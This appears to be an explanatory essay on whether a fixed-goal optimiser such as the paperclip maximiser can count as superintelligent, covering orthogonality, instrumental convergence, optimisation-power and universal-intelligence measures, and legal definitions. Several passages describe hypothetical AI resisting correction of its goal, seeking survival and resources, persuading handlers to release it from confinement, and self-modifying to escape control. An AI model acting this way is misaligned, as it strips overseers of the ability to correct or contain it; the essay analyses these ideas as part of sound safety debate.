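# Can an optimiser with fixed final goals be superintelligent? What "super" means for a goal-directed system

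## The question, the paperclip story and the terms it needs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the term "superintelligence" for a hypothetical mind that far outperforms human minds. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defined it as an intellect far better than even the ablest people at almost everything, from social skills and creative work in science to "general wisdom".

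Writers disagree about whether to call a machine "superintelligent" if it is extremely capable but never asks whether its goal is worth pursuing. Suppose a machine outthinks all of humanity in physics, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and its only goal is to make paperclips. On one view, this machine is plainly superintelligent because it achieves its goal better than anyone else could. On the other view, it is not superintelligent, because "intelligence" ought to include seeing that paperclips are not worth sacrificing a planet for, and acting accordingly.

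This dispute is partly about what "superintelligent" means. But people on both sides draw conclusions from their definitions about which machines could exist and how much we should fear them, and those conclusions need separate arguments.

### The story as Bostrom told it

The famous paperclip story takes up little space in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which mentions paperclips only twice. The first mention is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. The story itself comes a few pages later. Well-intentioned programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip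 factories.

Bostrom wanted the first passage to warn readers against projecting human psychology onto machines. In the same paragraph he describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to rebel, and he finds nothing implausible in that either. Paperclips stand in for any goal. The second passage supports his point that whoever builds such a system chooses its starting motivations and may get no chance to correct them, because the system could be powerful enough to block the correction. The paper ends by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help remove other risks, so he did not offer the story as a reason against building it.

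Bostrom included "general wisdom" in his definition of superintelligence, and he held that a superintelligence could surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. Yet in the same paper he counted the paperclip machine as a superintelligence. He saw no conflict because he distinguished working out the right answer to a moral question from having a motive to act on it. His critics doubt that the two can be separated so cleanly.

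The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, as well as from Bostrom. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky first mentioned such a machine on a mailing list and has since said that readers took the wrong lesson from it. He had in mind a machine whose designers aim at a quite different goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks random to a human. Most people instead imagine that somebody told the machine to make paperclips. The two versions describe different accidents with the same result, so the difference matters to how likely such a machine is, but not to whether it counts as superintelligent.

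### Goals, final and instrumental

A goal-directed system is one that selects its actions by their expected effect on some outcome. "Wants" is shorthand for this pattern of selection, and nobody in the debate needs the machine to feel a craving. A utility function makes the pattern exact: it is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the system ranks higher. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the machine's function as linear in the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip number *i* lasts *tᵢ* seconds, then

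U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and one paperclip that lasts ten years is worth as much as ten that last a year each.

Since the machine cannot be certain what its actions will bring about, it compares plans by the expected value of U. Suppose one plan yields a million paperclips for sure, while another has a one-in-ten chance of yielding twenty million and otherwise yields none, and all the paperclips would last equally long. The second plan has an expected yield of two million, so the machine chooses it. U has no term for people, forests or works of art, so they affect the choice only where they affect the paperclips. A real machine could not compare every possible plan, but Yudkowsky notes that the main ideas still hold as long as the machine always prefers, among the plans it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

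Paperclips are this machine's final goal (also called a terminal goal), which means it pursues them for their own sake. It will also pursue instrumental goals, such as steel, electricity and a knowledge of metallurgy, but only because they serve the final goal. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more. If the machine discovers that plastic makes acceptable paperclips, it may stop seeking steel.

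A fixed-goal optimiser is a system that selects actions according to a single final goal, which its own reasoning never replaces. The paperclip machine is the standard example, and the usual explanation for why it keeps its goal is that changing it would mean fewer paperclips. The definition still allows an engineer with access to the code to overwrite the goal. It also allows the machine to discuss goals at length and predict what a moral philosopher would think of its own, as long as this reflection doesn't lead it to adopt a new final goal. Humans are a poor comparison because, as Bostrom allowed, our drives and ideals compete and we may have no single top goal to keep or lose.

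### A narrow goal is not a narrow competence

Calling the paperclip machine "narrow" can confuse a narrow goal with narrow competence. A program that plays the board game Go better than any person has both. It selects moves only by whether they help it win, and it cannot book a train or design a bridge. Bostrom excluded the chess computer Deep Blue from his definition of superintelligence because it was smart in only one domain.

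The paperclip maximiser has a narrow goal, like the Go program, but much broader competence. To turn a planet into factories, it would need to mine, build, do original science and deal with the people who tried to stop it. Bostrom supposed that a superintelligence might persuade its handlers to release it even if it were confined to an isolated computer and could communicate only through a text interface. To do that, it would need a detailed understanding of people, including their moral feelings. It would have good reason to acquire this understanding, but no reason to share those feelings.

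Some critics deny that the two kinds of narrowness can separate like this. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a contest in which every algorithm that can run on finite hardware controls a robot body in a simulated earth for a long time. The winner is the algorithm with the highest expected number of paperclips. The essay argues that the winner could not question its goal, since doubt would reduce its paperclip count. It concludes that the winner would therefore lack self-reflection and ethical understanding, and would be a bundle of specialised programs with no general intelligence. It is plausible that the winner under that scoring rule could not question its goal, but the essay gives too little support for the conclusions it draws from this. A system that refuses to replace one goal might still reason well about everything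 else, including ethics as a subject.

### Two theses about capable agents

The claim that great competence can go with a goal like making paperclips is called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom states it this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He adds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, nearly every point would mark an agent that could exist. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This is narrower than the 2003 definition, which included general wisdom, and readers who apply the older definition to the thesis will find it much less believable.

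"More or less" allows for exceptions that Bostrom lists himself. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal. A system may need a certain amount of processing power before a goal can guide its decisions. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, noticed that limited memory rules out combinations of intelligence and goals only at the low end of intelligence, and asked why some should not also be ruled out at the high end. He also complained that Bostrom gives no formal defence of the thesis and only fends off objections. That is a little harsh, since Bostrom does argue, though in only one sentence, that a search for the best plan can serve any goal.

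The stipulation "in principle" is also important, because it limits the thesis to which agents are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence some chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings. Elsewhere in the paper he suggests that a machine that values only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is a separate claim about engineering, and a person could reject it while accepting the thesis.

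The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would, in a wide range of situations, seek many of the same means to achieve them, such as their own survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also includes preserving their current final goals. Even an agent with the modest goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued and it didn't expect another action to better serve its goal.

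The dispute draws on an older disagreement in philosophy. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that reason tells people what is true and how to get what they want, but that a belief moves nobody to act without some desire to go with it. Immanuel Kant held that reason can also set ends, so that a rational being can recognise through reason alone that it must pursue some things and must not do others, whatever it happens to want. The paperclip maximiser fits Hume's account, but a Kantian may reply that it is not fully rational, however well it calculates. Bostrom draws support from Hume's view but does not depend on it. He argues that even if moral beliefs can move an agent by themselves, a strong enough standing desire for something else could override them, and that a very capable machine might never acquire such beliefs.

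### The word, the possible systems and the danger

It helps to separate three questions: what the word "superintelligence" should apply to, what kinds of system can exist, and which of those systems are dangerous. Many writers on the subject answer one and assume they have answered the others.

In the self-published essay *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Morari argues that ethical cognition is part of what intelligence is. He calls the paperclip maximiser "a logical contradiction" and concludes that the greater danger lies in failing to build superintelligence. If his premise is a definition, the contradiction applies only to machines that meet it, and the definition would not stop other machines from covering the earth with factories. If the premise is a claim about what physical machines can do, as he seems to intend, it needs evidence about machines, which the meaning of a word cannot provide.

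Whether a paperclip maximiser could be built is a separate question from whether it should be called "superintelligent". If everyone agreed to reserve that word for minds that can question and revise their goals, the maximiser would need another name, perhaps "superhuman optimiser", but it would be no harder to build. And even if someone proved that such a machine could exist, people could still disagree about what to call it.

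Whether a fixed-goal optimiser can be superintelligent is also a separate question from whether it would be dangerous. A fixed-goal optimiser is no threat if it has very little optimisation power, meaning that it can hardly push the world towards the outcomes it ranks highly. A powerful one might be welcome if its fixed goal really was the good of humanity, and Bostrom hoped for such a machine in 2003. A dangerous system need not be intelligent, since an epidemic can kill millions of people and nobody supposes that the virus is intelligent. A system that can question its goals is not necessarily safe either. A commenter under *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* granted that the most successful paperclip maximiser would not doubt its goal, but pointed out that someone could still build a machine that does question itself and is dangerous to humans.

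The standard argument for catastrophe depends partly on what its terms mean. The forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, by a co-author of a philosophical critique of the argument, reconstructs it from two premises: that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Both premises speak of intelligence, and Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the word changes meaning between them. If they are right, the argument fails as it stands, but that would not show that fixed-goal optimisers are impossible or harmless.

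The demand for self-questioning would be more than a matter of wording if a machine that could not question its goal were, for that reason, also worse at science or strategy. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* suggests as much, warning that a system barred from doubting its goal would have a "blind spot" with uncertain consequences for the rest of its thinking. If this is true, it limits how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a fixed-goal optimiser could become, whatever we call it.

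## Superintelligence as skill at reaching given goals

Several writers have tried to define the skill that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis calls intelligence, either by measuring how well a system reaches its goals or by specifying how many tasks it must do better than people. Their definitions take the goals as given, whether or not those goals are worth having.

### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on a system's power to push outcomes towards those it ranks highly. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences. Take the outcome that the system reached, count the outcomes that are at least as good (including that one), and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well. Such chances are usually minute, so he converts them with a logarithm:

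optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the system hit a target half as large.

Suppose a problem has 1,024 equally likely outcomes, ranked from best to worst with no ties. If a system reaches the best one, only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least that good, and since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, the system scores 10 bits. If it reaches the second best, 2 outcomes in 1,024 are at least that good, or 1 in 512, so it scores 9 bits. An outcome halfway down the ranking scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0.

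No system can score more than 10 bits on this problem. Any problem with a fixed list of outcomes has a maximum score, and people have already reached it on some problems. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence would play it no better. A machine can be superhuman only at tasks where the best human performance can be improved on.

The score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best outcome scores 9 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. Yudkowsky addresses this by noting that anyone who knows the system's utility function, and not only its ranking of outcomes, can instead ask how improbably high the expected utility of its plan is.

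The score depends heavily on how people count the outcomes. If someone divides the best of the 1,024 outcomes into 1,025 versions that differ only in where some dust settles, the list grows to 2,048 entries, and 1,025 of them tie for best. A system that reaches one of them scores almost exactly 1 bit, where before it scored 10 bits for doing the same thing. There is an obvious way to count positions in a board game but not states of a planet, so whoever applies the measure to a planet has to choose one.

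Anyone measuring this skill also has to choose a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the system. Suppose a patient takes a doctor's pill and recovers. If three patients in four get over the infection untreated, the recovery scores about 0.4 bits, but if only one in 1,024 does, it scores 10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum post that reviews several proposals, represents the baseline as a "default distribution". This can describe what we expect if the agent does nothing or if it takes some default action. These baselines can differ greatly, as when an airline pilot lets go of the controls instead of flying the usual route.

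Yudkowsky thinks people often shift the baseline without noticing. A solution that is obvious to humans doesn't seem improbable to them, even if no chimpanzee could find it, so they give a machine no credit for finding it. He suggested that this is one reason people kept saying AI had made no progress.

The ranking can also cause problems, because someone can invent it after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so anyone can toss a coin thirty times, invent a mind that wanted exactly the resulting sequence, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to something only if doing so shortens our description of what happens, even after we add the length of the goal's description. This rules out the invented mind, because describing its goal takes as long as writing down the tosses.

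So a score in bits always depends on a particular ranking of outcomes. This works well for a fixed-goal optimiser, which keeps one ranking throughout. If a system replaced its final goal halfway through, a scorer would have to decide whether to judge the result by the old goal or the new one, and the formula doesn't specify which.

Readers of the post doubted that the bits measured intelligence. One asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people reach improbable goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain, and the post ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Another reader complained that the score leaves out the number of trials and mostly reflects the size of the problem. The complaint is fair, because a machine that tries all 1,024 options and keeps the best one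 scores the same 10 bits as a machine that goes straight to the best one. The word "efficient" is meant to separate the two machines, but the formula has no term for efficiency.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

"Cross-domain" raises the further difficulty of how to combine a system's results on many different problems into one score. Legg and Hutter had already offered a formula for this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, took the common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it mathematically.

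In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Their first example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the player gets a reward for guessing correctly. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. A good learner would also keep count and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

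The formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The formula places no conditions on what goes on inside it.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
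- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They illustrate this with a common kind of intelligence-test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone says 10, though a certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average when simpler environments have more weight, so the formula makes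 this habit part of intelligence.

V is an expected reward, so luck doesn't affect the score. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to a series of $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" Each "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when the man shoots the player for saying it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" that time and survive. They say that "yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

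Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 bits and 5 bits, and so weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A collects a reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other, so it scores 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225. Agent B collects 0.6 and 0.8, so it scores 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.175. A ranks as more intelligent even though B does reasonably well in both environments and A fails completely in one. Even a perfect result in the second environment would raise B's score only to about 0.181.

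Under this formula, doing well in "a wide range of environments" therefore means doing well mainly in the simple ones, not in the largest number of them. Deep Blue scores badly because chess has little weight and the program gets almost no reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

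AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that it might be in, gives each a probability that starts from the weights above and changes with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a program can compute the measure only in the limit, so a practical test can only approximate it.

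The formula also has no threshold above which an agent counts as superintelligent. Legg and Hutter were unsure even where to place humans on its scale. They thought much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human sense organs, and that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

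K depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a text depends on the language it is written in. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a constant, because a program can translate between the two. But K is an exponent in the formula, so even a small constant matters. Take a second machine on which the complexities of the two environments above are the other way round:

| | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score if complexities are 2 and 5 bits | Score if complexities are 5 and 2 bits |
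|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.028 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

B is now far ahead, though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose among simple reference machines. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure can be unbiased only if the machine is restricted in some way.

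Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how low AIXI can score. AIXI has to begin with some particular action, and a computer can describe an environment in which that action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings full reward forever. Some choice of weights, with a matching reference machine, therefore gives this environment almost all the weight. Under those weights, AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

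Leike and Hutter also show that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores as close as you like to the maximum under some choice of weights. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, then gives no reward from then on. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped to devise, is "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a good test of what makes a machine natural. An earlier attempt to derive a preferred set of machines from how easily they simulate one another failed because the mathematics has no such solution. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't help much, because somebody then has to choose the standard.

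This criticism weakens the formula more than the informal idea behind it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, and rejects only the use of Occam's razor to justify the mathematics. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the score to think about what happens as a system masters larger and larger classes of tasks, and say they do not use it literally.

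In this framework, the agent's goal comes from the environment, which gives out rewards for the agent to collect. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to one goal. They also could not assume that every agent would understand instructions. So they used rewards, as people do with animals, which will learn many different tricks for the same treat. They write that "in a sense" the agent's goal is fixed, though what it has to do for its reward varies endlessly.

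AIXI, their example of a superintelligent agent, is therefore a fixed-goal optimiser. It learns everything it can about where rewards come from but never evaluates whether those rewards are worth having. Accepting this definition means accepting that a fixed-goal optimiser can be superintelligent, at least in theory.

### Better than people at how many things?

Most definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with people and give no formula. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the term slightly less strictly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains" of interest. The book describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.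 A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of anything that exists today.

A fixed-goal optimiser could take any of these forms, but a collective has a single final goal only if something keeps all its members working towards it.

*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Morris and colleagues, separates how well a system performs from how many things it can do. Their table has rows for levels of performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and columns for narrow and general systems. The chess program Stockfish is classed as superhuman and narrow. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman and general, and they had no example of one. The columns classify systems by competence, not goals, so the paperclip maximiser would count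 as general.

Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to beat large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman only in single domains. As an example, they describe tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the year because people with better tools can do more. Without some limit on tools, a group of humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task.

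In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. They call a mind superintelligent if it is much better than any human at almost every problem of either kind, at least where there is room for improvement. The last condition excludes games like noughts and crosses, which humans can already play perfectly. "Steering" is close to the old idea of optimisation power, and it applies equally to any goal.

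The word is also used in politics. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The demand does not define superintelligence, but a note above it refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without mentioning tasks. Companies use the word in much the same way. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, written for Microsoft AI, Suleyman (2025) says that artificial general intelligence is often seen as matching human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that.

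Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

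The part about matching humans sets an unusually low bar. It could cover a machine that did no better than an ordinary person over a broad range of tasks, which Genewein and colleagues would call human-level. The part about disempowerment makes danger part of the word's meaning. That may be sensible in a law meant to prevent a danger, but anyone who uses this definition cannot then present "superintelligence could disempower humanity" as a discovery.

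An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's unofficial summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would probably look closely at projects that aim at superintelligence, because it must assess systems that work on their own for long stretches, think at least as well as people in most fields, and may be able to rewrite themselves to escape human control. A fixed-goal optimiser might well modify itself to reach its goal more effectively, and nothing in this description requires it to modify the goal.

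### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects to the idea that minds fall on a single scale of intelligence, with animals low down, people higher up and superintelligence above them. A machine may be far ahead of people at some things and behind them at others, with strengths and weaknesses that no human has. If so, "more intelligent than any human" may have no definite meaning. Genewein and colleagues partly agree, accepting that actual systems may have uneven abilities compared with humans, even if a theoretical score rises smoothly.

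Agents A and B above illustrate his worry. Each is better than the other in one environment, so which of them is more intelligent depends on weights that somebody has to choose. But the objection has less force against a system that beats every human at every task, because we don't need a common scale to say that it outperforms them.

Definitions that use "virtually all" are meant to stay close to this easy case. They still need a list of tasks, and, as with outcomes, the share depends on how the list is divided. Someone who divides mathematics into fifty tasks and cookery into one will get a different share from someone who does the reverse. This leaves borderline cases open, but it doesn't particularly disadvantage a fixed-goal optimiser. A paperclip maximiser with uneven abilities, for example, is no harder to classify than a machine with the same abilities and a better goal.

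### What a system can do and what it is disposed to do

A more direct reason to doubt that a paperclip maximiser "outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" is that it doesn't do most of them. Left to itself, it would never compose a string quartet or look for a cure for malaria, because neither makes paperclips. To count it as superintelligent under a definition based on breadth, we have to distinguish what a system can do from what it is disposed to do.

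We already distinguish between what people can do and what they choose to do. A woman who is fluent in French but refuses to speak it still has the ability, and we could find out by giving her a good enough reason to use it. The same test works on the maximiser. If we offer it a shipload of steel for a string quartet and it writes a better one than any living composer could, it had the ability before the offer. A machine that would pass this test on virtually every task meets the definitions of superintelligence based on breadth, even if it spends all its time in the factory.

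Under the Sanders and Casar summary, whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on the capabilities it has, or could easily acquire through modification, and not on what it intends. A machine able to overthrow the government would count even if its only final goal was human welfare and it would never do so.

The distinction matters little for optimisation power in bits, which is measured against the system's own ranking of outcomes. If the maximiser reaches one of the outcomes it ranks highest, it scores highly, and quartets don't affect the score.

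Legg and Hutter's measure needs the distinction but doesn't make it. It adds up the reward an agent is expected to collect and ignores how much the agent could have collected if it had tried. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimises expected reward and so gets the lowest possible score. They remark that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns a minimiser into a maximiser. The twins are equally clever by any ordinary standard, but the measure places them at opposite ends of the scale. Legg and Hutter seem to have noticed the problem, since they say that the least intelligent agent is one that acts at random, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

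A paperclip maximiser that did not care about the reward signal could score almost anywhere on this scale. We can fix this by measuring how much reward the agent would collect if reward served its goal, for instance if somebody gave it paperclips for earning reward. The revised measure can accommodate the maximiser, but it measures what the agent is able to do rather than what it does, and ability is harder to observe. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

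It is sometimes hard to separate a system's skill from its goals. Suppose the task is to leave the universe with as few paperclips as possible. Nobody can reward the paperclip maximiser with paperclips for doing this, because the reward would spoil the result. We might still say that it could do the task, since it knows more about paperclips than anyone. But "could" here means that a different machine, with the same planning ability and the opposite goal, would do it. This comparison is exact for AIXI and its twin, because the rewards are a separate term in the mathematics, so we can reverse them without changing anything else. If a system acquired its knowledge and preferences through the same training, it may not be clear what would count as the same machine with a different goal.

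"Can" is also ambiguous between having a skill and being able to acquire it. A maximiser that has never had a reason to learn about wine might do worse than a good sommelier today and much better after a week of study. Legg and Hutter's measure includes what the agent learns as it acts. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is fairly compared with a model's design and training method, not with a trained model. If being able to acquire a skill counts, the maximiser gets credit for tasks it has never attempted. Otherwise it may fall short of "virtually all" domains, because it has never needed skill in most of them.

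Some tasks seem to include a motive. A machine that comforts a dying man because someone has promised it steel may choose its words better than any nurse. But it has done what a kind nurse does only if kindness is one of the usual reasons for doing the task rather than part of the task itself. The same problem arises in deciding whether "all domains" includes ethics.

The hardest case is questioning one's own final goal. The maximiser can describe how a person comes to give up a lifelong aim, and it may correctly predict what would persuade someone to do so, but by definition its own reasoning never leads it to replace its goal. Someone who defines intelligence as skill at reaching given goals will call this only a disposition, like the woman's refusal to speak French, while someone who thinks intelligence includes judging one's goals will say the machine lacks an ability. Offering it paperclips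 cannot settle the disagreement. The machine might let somebody install a new goal if the offer were large enough, but it would agree for the sake of the paperclips, not because it doubted that they were worth making.

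## Superintelligence as the capacity to revise goals

Another group of writers thinks that a mind shows its intelligence partly in what it decides to pursue. On this view, a machine that could never stop pursuing paperclips would lack something essential, however good it was at making them. These writers disagree about what it would lack, partly because "changing a goal" can mean at least four things.

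### Four ways to change a goal

The least demanding kind of goal revision is changing a subgoal. The paperclip maximiser does this when it switches from steel to plastic, and every competent planner must be able to change its subgoals.

Reinterpreting a goal means working out what an unchanged goal refers to after one's picture of the world has changed. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a machine programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. If the machine concludes that there are no souls, its goal no longer refers to anything. It would be reinterpreting the goal if it looked for the nearest thing its designers could have meant, and replacing it if it took up an unrelated goal, such as studying astronomy. If it settled on maximising the number of people who die contented, we could argue for either description.

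An agent replaces a final goal when it stops pursuing one thing for its own sake and starts pursuing another instead. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* offers contraception as a human parallel, since evolution shaped us to pass on our genes and we now routinely thwart that aim. But most people never pursued the spread of their genes for its own sake. They wanted sex, company and sometimes children, and contraception serves those wants quite well. So people who use it can act against what evolution shaped them to do without replacing a final goal of their own.

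Inventing a goal means thinking of an aim that nobody supplied, which doesn't require replacing any goal of one's own. For example, a paperclip maximiser that designed games to pay for steel could invent new aims for the players without adopting any of them. Conversely, someone who converts to a neighbour's religion may replace a final goal without inventing one.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a proposed scale for rating how far AI systems direct themselves, ranks several of these abilities. At level 2, a system follows templates to split an assigned goal into subtasks, and at level 3 it adapts the subtasks as it works. At level 4, it generates long-term objectives of its own. At level 5, it defines its own "core purpose" and overrides any assigned task that conflicts with it. However, a system can override assigned tasks without having chosen its purpose. The paperclip maximiser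 never chose to value paperclips, but it would override any order that reduced the number it could make, so refusing orders does not show that a system has questioned its goal.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers". They can in principle understand anything that has an explanation, because they can guess at new explanations, criticise them and test them. He thinks that choosing what to think about is part of the same creative activity. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and does not mechanically translate them into actions.

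*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* is an unsigned reply to people who share Deutsch's outlook. ("Crit rats" are critical rationalists, who follow Karl Popper in holding that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism.) The reply begins with a summary of their position, which it says they had so far accepted as fair. In their view, a creative mind's goals are ideas like any others, which it can criticise and tends to improve. It may start with inborn leanings, but it can overcome them, as a person who is afraid of heights can learn to enjoy skydiving. They think anyone who fixed a machine's goals in advance would have to stop it from criticising some of its own ideas, which would either ruin its creativity or turn it into a kind of slave.

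So Deutsch thinks that even ordinary human general intelligence requires the ability to both replace goals and invent new ones. If people can understand any explanation, given enough time and memory, a superintelligence could only be faster than we are or remember more. On this view, a fixed-goal optimiser would not be a superintelligence, because it would lack even the kind of general intelligence that people have.

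Universality doesn't establish this, though. A universal explainer can understand the goal of protecting forests and every argument for it, but it can also understand the goal of making paperclips, so understanding doesn't determine which goal it will pursue. *First Response* accepts that a machine's goals would be ideas in its memory, and even expects them to change more easily than ours, since the machine could edit its own code. It disputes only that criticism would improve them by our standards.

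Deutsch has also accepted a test that a fixed-goal optimiser might pass. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. But a paperclip maximiser might want a theory of quantum gravity to work out how much matter it could collect from around black holes. It could then truthfully explain that it chose the problem because the solution would help it make more paperclips. An examiner could then ask why it wants paperclips, but people also run out of answers when they are repeatedly asked why they want something.

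### Weinbaum and Veitas on how goals arise

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, criticise Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it starts with an agent that already has a goal. Setting a goal means setting a problem, and they think general intelligence begins earlier, when problems take shape.

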